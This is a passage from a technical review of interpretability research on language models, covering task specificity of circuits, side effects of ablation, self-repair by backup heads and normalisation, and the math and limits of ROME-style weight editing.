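A gap near zero means that ablating the task's own circuit is no worse for it than ablating the others' circuits. To measure how similar two circuits are, Li and Subramani used the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

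J(A, B) = |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A ∪ S_B|

where S_A and S_B are the two sets of components. (The 78% for IOI and Colored Objects is a Jaccard index of 0.78.)

The gaps below are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the six tasks. EAP-IG and RelP are the two attribution methods.

| Model | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
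| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| **Mean** | **0.7** | **5.4** | **29.4** | **26.8** |

Circuits of heads and blocks were hardly specific to their tasks, and the 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. Neuron circuits were clearly specific in every model. Results were similar with mean ablation, where the average gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

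### One gap worked by hand

Take addition in Gemma 2 2B, with the neuron circuits that EAP-IG found. Li and Subramani report these results as shares of the model's normal accuracy on each task. Ablating addition's own circuit removed 100% of that accuracy. Ablating another task's circuit removed, on average, somewhere between 26% and 31%, a range they give for addition and the three multiple-choice tasks together. The gap for addition is therefore between

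100 − 31 = 69% and 100 − 26 = 74%

of normal accuracy. Gemma 2 2B normally gets about 80% of the additions right, so this corresponds to some 55 to 59 percentage points.

The same calculation gives gaps of 24% to 46% for the three multiple-choice tasks, where removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 55% to 72%. For Boolean logic and IOI, the gap was about zero. The model's average gap, 29.7% of normal accuracy, combines one task with a very specific circuit, three with moderately specific circuits and two with no measurable specificity.

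A gap of zero can also arise in different ways, so the gap is informative only alongside the size of drop(A, A). With heads and blocks, ablating the other tasks' circuits did as much harm as ablating the task's own. With neurons on IOI, ablating the task's own circuit did no harm. On Boolean logic, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the test prompts was already close to chance, so it had almost no accuracy to lose.

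### Why circuits of heads and blocks were not specific

Li and Subramani attribute the small gaps to overlap between the tasks' circuits. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the circuits that the two attribution methods found for the same task. Changing the method therefore changed a circuit more than changing the task did.

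Much of this overlap is hard to avoid in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% of its components has 24. EAP-IG scores MLP blocks so highly that they fill an average of 23.7 of those 24 places on addition prompts. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 must share at least 22. Ablating such a circuit removes nearly every MLP block, which would damage performance on almost any task.

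But overlap can't be the whole explanation. RelP circuits for different tasks shared fewer components, with an index of about 0.38, yet outside the Gemma models their gaps were still close to zero. As a control, Li and Subramani ablated random sets of the same size, with the same mix of heads and blocks. On average, ablating the RelP circuits reduced accuracy more than ablating these random sets did, but only by 11% of normal accuracy. Some of the damage may therefore come from removing a tenth of the model's components, whichever ones they are.

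Li and Subramani also split pairs of circuits into components that both tasks used and components that only one used, this time keeping only those that appeared on every prompt. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components used by only one task usually harmed other tasks about as much as that task. But ablating the components used only by addition cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. A circuit of heads and blocks can therefore contain components specific to its task even when the circuit as a whole doesn't look specific.

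These results don't directly contradict Merullo and colleagues, who patched only attention heads on their two main tasks and left the MLP blocks running. Their 25 shared components are all heads, whereas the components Li and Subramani found in common across tasks were mostly MLP blocks. But the results do mean that a high overlap between two circuits needs to be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks before anyone takes it as evidence of a common algorithm.

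### Specific neurons, but rarely the same ones

The neuron circuits have a different weakness. Li and Subramani measured how much of the circuit for a single prompt belongs to the circuit for the whole task:

reuse = average over prompts i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where S is the task's circuit and Cᵢ the circuit for prompt i. For heads and blocks, the median was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons it was 3.9% and 4.5%. When they required a neuron to appear on 85% of prompts instead of half, reuse was effectively zero. The few neurons that do recur still matter, since ablating them cost about half of normal accuracy more than ablating random neurons did. But most of the neurons that influence the answer to one prompt are missing from the description of the task.

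Li and Subramani's results on IOI suggest a reason. They repeated the experiments on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders in place of neurons. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the features that scored highest on each individual prompt sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

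Something similar is plausible for neurons. The neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds "John" to the residual stream could help on a prompt whose answer is "John", but not on one whose answer is "Mary". Low reuse might then mean that many neurons deal with particular content that appears in only some of the task's prompts, rather than that the attribution scores are mostly noise. Li and Subramani did not test this for neurons.

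Features were otherwise not much better than neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, but most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy, nearly the same as for neurons. However, feature circuits needed only about a tenth as many units, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Using a larger set of features did not increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

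High reuse doesn't prove that a circuit is good either. Li and Subramani followed the heads and blocks of another model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training, this time counting only components that appeared on at least 95% of prompts. Reuse was highest early in training, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, but the model was still near chance on most tasks then, so the recurring components were not enabling it to solve them.

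### The 17 components that every task used

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen of them are MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani did not analyse further. They speculate that such blocks do general work, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a useful form.

For the other three, which are attention heads, they recorded where each one attends from the end of 16 prompts per task:

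- **L4H10** puts 76% of its attention on the first token and 10% on the body of the prompt, so it behaves mostly as a sink.
- **L15H18** puts 74% on the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. This includes 34% on the digits in addition, 47% on the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% on the names in IOI.
- **L9H21** divides its attention between the first token and the prompt. On the multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer letters more than about nine in ten heads do.

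L15H18 could perform one general operation, like the heads that find and copy relevant content in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If so, its presence in all six circuits would reflect a shared method, but one so general that it would explain little about how the model adds numbers or tracks names. Attention patterns alone can't confirm this because they don't show what the head writes.

### Domains instead of tasks

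In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether models have separate neurons for broad kinds of thinking. They chose four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain, and assembled 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They tested six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

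Han and colleagues compared two versions of each problem that had different answers, and for each task they kept the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The sets of neurons for two tasks had an average Jaccard index of 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains. When they grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

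For two sets of equal size, an index of 12.9% means that each task shares about 23% of its top neurons with the other, and 3.0% means about 6%. Most of the top neurons therefore differ between tasks, even within a domain. Two random sets of this size would have an index of only 0.05%, so the overlap between domains, though small, is about 60 times what chance would produce. This suggests that quite a few neurons matter in more than one domain.

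Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons found for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not. The effect varied a good deal between domains:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
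| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The average also depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. Giving the four domains equal weight would lower the average from 25.9% to about 19%. Several of the formal tasks are closely related, such as the same kind of addition in digits and in words, so one would expect them to share neurons.

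Tasks in a domain also tend to share vocabulary and prompt formats. Han and colleagues controlled for this by measuring how similar the prompts were in meaning and wording, and domain still predicted neuron overlap. They also ran the method on GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. The method separated the language tasks from the other tasks but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests the datasets alone don't produce the divisions. The GPT-2 test is an imperfect control because the model mostly preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem, so there was little difference for attribution scores to measure.

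### How far the two studies agree

Li and Subramani warn that circuits may not be specific to their tasks, while Han and colleagues report a modular organization. These results are compatible, because Han and colleagues studied only neurons, and Li and Subramani also found specificity in neurons. Nobody has yet tested whether heads and blocks in the larger models divide by domain.

The thresholds are closer than they look. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of neurons on each prompt, but few neurons passed the second requirement of appearing on half the prompts. In Gemma 2 2B the final circuits averaged about 0.9% of all neurons, roughly ten times the share that Han and colleagues kept. Han and colleagues also tried other thresholds, with the ablations run on one model, Qwen2.5-32B:

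| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Drop within a domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0% | 16.6% |

As the sets grow, the damage spreads to other tasks and the contrast weakens. Li and Subramani saw the same trend. Their EAP-IG gap for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they kept the top 30% on each prompt. How specific a neuron circuit seems therefore depends on the cut-off, and the most specific neurons rank near the top.

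The ablations measure different things. Li and Subramani set neurons to zero, whereas Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on the other version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer and produces larger drops. In Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning was 32.9% with replacement but 6.2% when Han and colleagues set the same neurons to zero.

Replacement also misses neurons that the model needs if their activation is the same on both versions. Other domains might therefore depend on the same neurons despite their small drops. The zero-ablation check makes this less likely for the top 0.1% of neurons, because the drops in other domains were at most 1.3%.

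The effect of model size is harder to assess because the largest model in one study is a sixth the size of the smallest in the other, and the two groups used different tasks and methods. Li and Subramani suggest that larger models might have room for circuits that are both consistent and distinct. Han and colleagues found a similar contrast between domains in models with 24 and 123 billion parameters, but did not measure consistency across prompts.

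The most important difference is what counts as specific. Suppose that ablating the neurons for adding two numbers also ruins the model's ability to add three. Measured by a specificity gap, this would count against the circuit, because another task's circuit did as much harm as the task's own. Han and colleagues would count it as evidence of a module for formal reasoning. They never tested a task's neurons on that same task, so their results can't show whether any neurons are specific to a task within its domain.

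Li and Subramani's data are compatible with a division by domain. Only the two versions of ARC had clearly overlapping neuron circuits, with an index of 0.35 to 0.56. No other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19, including addition and Boolean logic. Han and colleagues would class both of those as formal reasoning, but in their data the average within that domain was only 14.2%. Together, the studies support expecting a neuron with a high score on one task to matter more for similar tasks than for distant ones, but they don't support naming a head or an MLP block after the task on which it scored highly.

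### Damage that runs one way

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ran a smaller cross-task test on groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. They linked features in neighbouring layers that became active on the same tokens of a prompt, and picked out the groups that represented a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". The tasks were facts about countries, translation of single words, and changes to verbs such as putting them in the past tense. The model normally got every question right. Its accuracy after the ablations was as follows:

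| Groups ablated | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

When the ablated groups and the questions came from the same task, Deng and colleagues left out questions about the ablated items. The 100% in the first cell therefore means that ablating the groups for one country and fact did not affect questions about other items in the task. These groups are specific to an item rather than to the whole task.

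The groups for verbs were much less specific, as ablating them harmed translation about as much as it harmed other verb questions. Ablating the translation groups, however, left the verb task at 100%. The Jaccard index is symmetric, so overlap alone could not have predicted this difference. To find out whether editing one task's circuit will harm another task, researchers have to ablate that circuit and test the other task.

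Part of the specificity in the table comes from the method. Before forming the groups, Deng and colleagues discarded every feature active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, which removes most of the features that many tasks would share. In preliminary experiments, ablating those common features made the model's output incoherent in grammar and meaning.

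## Why ablating or editing a component changes behaviour outside the task

A researcher picks a component for what it does on one task, but an ablation or weight edit applies to every text the model processes. Some of the damage on other text comes from losing work the component does there. Some comes from the replacement value, or from the way later components handle an altered residual stream. Later components can also compensate, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the component did little.

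### The component's other jobs stop

L10H7, the copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small, makes the right answer less likely on IOI prompts, but removing it makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found that ablating the head's direct effect on the logits raised the average loss on OpenWebText by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Ablating only its indirect effect through later components raised the loss by 0.0016.

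An average rise of 0.01 is small, but half of the head's benefit comes from 5% of predictions, and the rise on those is roughly ten times the average. Disabling head 1.4 in the docstring model at one position had a more extreme effect, making the model fail almost all the indentation prompts tested. A better ablation method would not and should not remove this kind of damage, because the model did depend on the component for these predictions.

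### The replacement value is wrong on other text

Let a(x) be a component's usual output on input x, r the value that replaces it, and g(x) the gradient of the chosen measure with respect to that output. To first order, the ablation changes the measure by

change on x ≈ g(x) · (r − a(x))

This is the attribution score with its sign reversed and r in place of the corrupted activation. The size of the effect depends on how far r is from the component's normal activation on that text.

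Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 3.8 and 4.2 on the task prompts, with a mean of 4, and is zero on most other text. Mean ablation over the task prompts sets the activation to 4 on every input. This changes it by at most 0.2 on the task but by 4 on most other text, where it switches on a neuron that would have been inactive. Attention heads have the same problem, since a name mover's average output over the three-name prompts would signal a name even in text without names, such as a recipe.

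Averaging the formula over a broad collection of text separates two parts of the effect:

average change ≈ ḡ · (r − ā) − Cov(g, a)

Here ḡ and ā are the averages of g and a over that text, and Cov(g, a) is their covariance, summed over the coordinates of the output. The covariance measures what the component contributes by responding to the text. The other term depends on the researcher's choice of r. It disappears if r is the component's average over the text used to measure the damage, but it may not if r is an average over task prompts. Even a broad average removes the error only on average, since r can still be far from the usual output on any one text. The linear estimate also becomes unreliable when the change is large.

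Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how much the strength of an ablation varies between prompts. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 favours neither verdict. Replacing the activation with v then amounts to a "dose" of

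λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about the verdict, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement.

For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0, as a researcher would want. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model towards "false" harder than the false statement does. On a second pair, with activations of 3.4 and 3.0, the same replacement value of 2 gives a dose of −6.

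Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of spread with both zero and mean ablation. Mean ablation was neutral on average, but pairs with a small difference between the two activations received large doses. So even on the task itself, using one replacement value for all prompts gives different prompts different doses.

### Later components read a changed stream

Even a well-chosen replacement changes the residual stream for every later component, and early components have more components after them. *The Hydra Effect* compared the direct and total effects of ablating layers in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the logits, while ablating the very last layers had only direct effects. The damage from an early ablation therefore occurs almost entirely in components that the researcher did not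 change, many of which also serve other tasks.

Normalisation is one route by which it spreads. Before each block reads the stream, and again before the model computes the logits, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. Taking one vector out changes that size and so rescales everything else. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the effect on a logit when nothing else changes between the ablated head and the output:

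change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

S and S′ are the sizes of the residual stream before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. Scaling the original logit by 1.02 adds 0.30, and removing the head's contribution, also scaled by 1.02, subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

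How often ablating a head shrinks the residual stream depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest, the stream shrank (S/S′ above 1) on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The formula describes the last normalisation before the logits, but the normalisation before each later block rescales that block's input in the same way, whatever the task.

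Later layers also respond to what earlier ones write. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer added on nearly all tokens. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if the two vectors are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. Scaling a layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

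An ablation in these models therefore also removes part of the correction that would have followed it. This pattern did not appear in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, which is a reason for caution about the many ablation results from GPT-2. The experiments covered whole layers, however, so they do not show which heads or neurons make the correction, or how it changes when a single one is removed.

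Side effects could also run only from earlier layers to later ones. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) multiplied the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, by 2.5. This lowered the model's fluency in poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. They attribute the difference to depth, since a change in layer 8 reaches the poetry neurons in layer 21, but the arithmetic in layer 8 is already complete by layer 21.

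The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper also reports that the layer 8 intervention had almost no effect on poetry. Before the intervention, the model gave the right answers to the arithmetic problems a probability of only 0.3% to 2.6%, so arithmetic could not have fallen by 8 points. A change in layer 21 can still alter the answer to a sum because it reaches the logits, even if it can't reach layer 8.

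### Self-repair hides damage

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Copy suppression explains part of this. Without the name movers, there is little copying left for L10H7 to suppress, so it lowers the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", by less. This partly offsets the loss of the name movers' contribution.

To quantify this repair, McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation, then divided each component's increase by the total. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the repair.

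Backup heads raise the logit of whatever they attend to. They attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, and more when the name movers are removed. Backup heads therefore compensate for the removal by attending more to "Mary", whereas negative heads compensate by attending less. It isn't clear exactly what either kind of head responds to. McDougall and colleagues found that the most obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary", had little effect on the repair.

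Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads moving names in the intact model on more general text. The name "backup head", which suggests a head that is idle until another component fails, therefore describes their role on IOI prompts better than their role elsewhere.

Ordinary ablation also tends to miss such heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of ablating each one alone. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time (chance would give 50%). Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew once the name movers were ablated raised this to 94%.

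### How much repair there is, and where it comes from

Repair also occurs in factual recall. *The Hydra Effect* ablated whole attention layers during this task and found that later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle depths. Usually one later attention layer contributed more. Late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the leading answer, but after the ablation they lowered it less. The model had trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This rules out Wang and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to repair themselves only because of dropout.

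Repair is less dependable on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on a million tokens of the Pile. Many late heads mattered less than their direct effects suggested, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the prediction improved. Normalisation alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they present only as a rough indication.

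Much of the remaining compensation came from a few neurons that normally counteract the head's effect and stopped doing so when it was ablated. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP block often made up for more than 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for this compensation on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

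If later components make up for an ablation on the task prompts but not on other text, the circuit will look unimportant for its own task even though ablating it harms other tasks. A comparison such as Li and Subramani's specificity gap would then understate how much the task normally relies on the circuit.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, give a full accounting for IOI. They zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the result as follows:

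harm at the output = contribution lost − suppression released − change in all other components − effect of normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, and normalisation for about 0.14. Copy suppression's share was about a third, close to the 39% in GPT-2 Small, but it fell as more heads were ablated. The suppression heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits before the ablation, so weaker suppression could restore at most that much.

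Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, removing about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each. They also measured the harm with the most important backup heads held at their normal outputs, and again with the suppression heads held at theirs too. All figures are in logits, and a negative figure means the model did better after the ablation.

| Model | Contribution lost | Harm with normal repair | Harm with backup heads held | Harm with both held |
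|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the ablated heads did nothing useful. In the larger models, most of the loss from ablation reaches the output. This is partly because the suppression heads subtract less in larger models, about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model. Some repair remains at 12B, where preventing the backup heads from responding still added about 0.3 logits of harm. These results all come from prompts built on IOI templates, so they aren't enough to conclude that large models repair less in general.

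### Whether the model reacts to damage

"Self-repair" suggests that components detect a fault and step in. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing of the kind happens. In their account, some components oppose a signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, and an ablation merely reveals this. For a later component r, they write its contribution to the verdict at dose λ as

contribution of r = own + γλ

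where "own" is what r contributes regardless of the ablated neurons and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, and a researcher who only compares the model before and after an ablation will see repair.

They fitted the line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5, where its median error in predicting contributions was 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 components that the ablated neurons could influence, 52 had reliably negative slopes and 16 had reliably positive ones. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. A straight line can describe a backup head that contributes almost nothing in the intact model, because a line with a negative slope can start near zero and rise as λ falls.

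The experiment is good evidence against a sudden switch within that range, but other smooth curves might also fit, and the line did not fit doses beyond −1. The main evidence comes from only one kind of question.

In this experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair that was checked. This need not conflict with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, which is a share of the head's direct effect rather than of the repair. The two experiments also used different ablations. Replacing an activation with its value from a matched statement need not reduce the residual stream's norm, but replacing it with the output from an unrelated text usually does. How much repair a researcher attributes to normalisation therefore depends partly on the replacement value.

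### The side effect of a rank-one edit

A weight edit is supposed to change one thing permanently without affecting anything else. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). For example, ROME changes the output matrix W of one MLP block to make a model place the Louvre in Rome. Each column of W is one neuron's output vector.

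In ROME, a "key" k is the list of the block's neuron activations at one token, here the last token of "Louvre". The block normally adds Wk to the stream. To make it add a chosen vector v* instead, the edit ΔW must satisfy ΔW k = d, where d = v* − Wk. Many matrices satisfy this equation, and ROME picks the one that changes the block's output least on ordinary text, measured by the average of ‖ΔW k′‖² over other keys k′.

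That average depends on the keys only through C, the average of k′k′ᵀ, which is their covariance without subtracting the mean. Minimising it subject to ΔW k = d, with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, gives ΔW = u kᵀC⁻¹ for some vector u. The constraint then requires u = d / (kᵀC⁻¹k), so

ΔW = d kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

At any other key k′, the block's output changes by s × d, where

s = (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

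The edit therefore adds the same vector d on every text, scaled by an amount that varies. This is much like adding a neuron to the block, but without a nonlinear function to keep its output near zero when s is small.

For example, suppose a block has two neurons, and on ordinary text the first neuron's squared activation averages 4, the second's averages 0.25, and the product of their activations averages zero. C is then diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, and C⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 4. If the edited key is (2, 1), then kᵀC⁻¹k = 0.25 × 2² + 4 × 1² = 5. For a key of (2, 0), the numerator is 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1, so s = 1/5 = 0.2.

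| Text | Key | s | s if C is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited subject | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| A similar subject | (2, 0.8) | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Unrelated text | (2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Text with the opposite sign | (2, −0.5) | −0.20 | 0.70 |

Every text activates the first neuron, so its activation carries little information about the subject. C⁻¹ reduces that neuron's weight, which lowers the side effect on unrelated text from 80% of the edit to 20%. A similar subject still receives most of the edit.

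The formula also gives the average side effect. Over the text used to estimate C, the mean of s² is exactly 1 / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and the average of kᵀC⁻¹k over all keys is the number of neurons in the block. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per block, so s is typically 1/√6,400, or about 1%, for an average key. The shift should therefore be very small for most unrelated text. This estimate doesn't cover text unlike the sample used to estimate C, such as code in a programming language missing from that sample.

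By contrast, the block adds the full edit in prompts that begin with the same subject. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the key at "Louvre" is identical in "The Louvre is in" and "The Louvre was designed by", and s is exactly 1 in both. Whether the second answer changes depends on how later components use the edit.

### Tests on edited models

Early specificity tests mostly used separate prompts about other subjects, where the formula predicts small values of s. *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) put the edited fact in front of the unrelated question, and specificity fell sharply. A model edited to place the Louvre in Rome could also connect Barack Obama with Rome if the prompt had mentioned the Louvre. Such a prompt contains a token where s is close to 1, and later attention heads can copy the block's output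 at that token into the answer to a different question.

Choosing a better layer may not prevent these side effects. Meng and colleagues chose where to edit partly by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the layers that restore a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the tracing results for a fact barely predicted which layer was best for editing it. This is less surprising given the derivation, which doesn't require the block to have stored the original fact. The edit needs a key that distinguishes the subject and a route from the subject's position to the answer, and many layers can provide both.

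Repeated edits are harder to contain. Edits to the same block do not alter its keys, so their side effects add up. Suppose each of 1,000 edits moves an unrelated key's output by 1/80 of the edit's size. The total shift will be about √1,000 / 80, or 40% of one full edit, if the shifts point in random directions, and 12.5 times a full edit if they all point the same way. Real edits presumably fall between the two, since many push towards similar kinds of answer.

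In experiments, the damage accumulates with repeated edits. Akshat Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) reported that models edited one fact at a time first forgot gradually and then collapsed abruptly, losing earlier edits and performing worse on other tasks. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested editing methods under more realistic conditions, without giving the model parts of the correct answer as it generated its own. The methods did much worse than earlier evaluations had suggested, and failed badly after 1,000 sequential edits.

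Changes to many layers at once have side effects too. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trained small additions to a model's weights so that fewer connections would be enough for a given task. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised perplexity on a separate set of texts to 1.37 times its original value. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The paper's main method rejected any step that raised this perplexity above 1.05 times its original value, but perplexity on WikiText-2, which was not used in this check, still rose by a median of 9%.

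### Limiting the side effects

Li and Subramani's results for neuron circuits suggest that ablating or editing smaller units changes less behaviour outside the task when unrelated jobs share a head or block but not the same neurons. A neuron can also serve several jobs, so the benefit depends on how well the smaller units separate them.

Researchers can also cut a connection instead of removing a whole component. This changes the component's output only for chosen later components, and the rest receive the usual value. When Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected backup heads, the backup heads' contribution hardly changed, although it had increased after a full ablation. A narrow cut can therefore avoid much of the repair that complicates ordinary ablations. The result also suggests that the backup heads respond to changes that reach them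 through other components.

Senthil Kumar's results show that a task may need few connections after training. Across the models tested on IOI, cutting the connections in the trained circuits reduced median accuracy from 99% to 52%, near the 50% expected by chance. Cutting the same number of random connections left it at 98%. But the perplexity check used the trained model with all its connections open, so it doesn't show how the cuts affect the model's performance on other text. A connection can also serve several functions. For instance, the one from the name movers to L10H7 could matter wherever the name movers copy something.

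Researchers can constrain how an edit changes the weights. ROME penalises changes on common keys through C. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and restricts the edit to directions that a sample of keys from existing knowledge hardly uses, so that ΔW k′ is close to zero for those keys. This greatly improved the results of repeated editing. Like C and Senthil Kumar's limit on perplexity, this restriction protects the kinds of text in the sample but offers less assurance about other text.

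Testing on broad text is therefore still necessary, and a single average can hide damage. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of Gemma 2 2B in which storing the weights at lower precision degraded 18.7% of the active features even though perplexity improved. Reporting the worst-affected tokens and separate results for code, dialogue and other languages would make such damage easier to find. A researcher can also use the first-order formula to choose what to test, by computing g(x) · (r − a(x)) over a large corpus and running the full ablation on the texts where the predicted harm is greatest. Most of these texts will probably look nothing like the task prompts.

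## What a description tied to one task leaves out, and when that is an error

To find a circuit, researchers choose a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, a measure of the model's answer, and a cut-off for what to include in the circuit. Each of these choices can leave some or even most of what a component does out of the description.

### Where off-task work drops out

The choice of prompts probably excludes more of a component's behavior than any other step in a circuit study. Head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small helps predict the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. IOI prompts contain no web addresses, so no later step in an IOI study can reveal this behavior.

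Comparing a clean prompt with a corrupted one excludes anything a component does equally on both. In a subject-verb agreement task, for example, the clean prompt might be "The parents" and the corrupted one "The parent". Suppose a neuron detects that a subject has just ended and raises the logits of all verbs. If its activation is 5 on both prompts, its attribution score is (5 − 5) × gradient = 0, however large the gradient. Setting the neuron to zero might still stop the model from predicting a verb.

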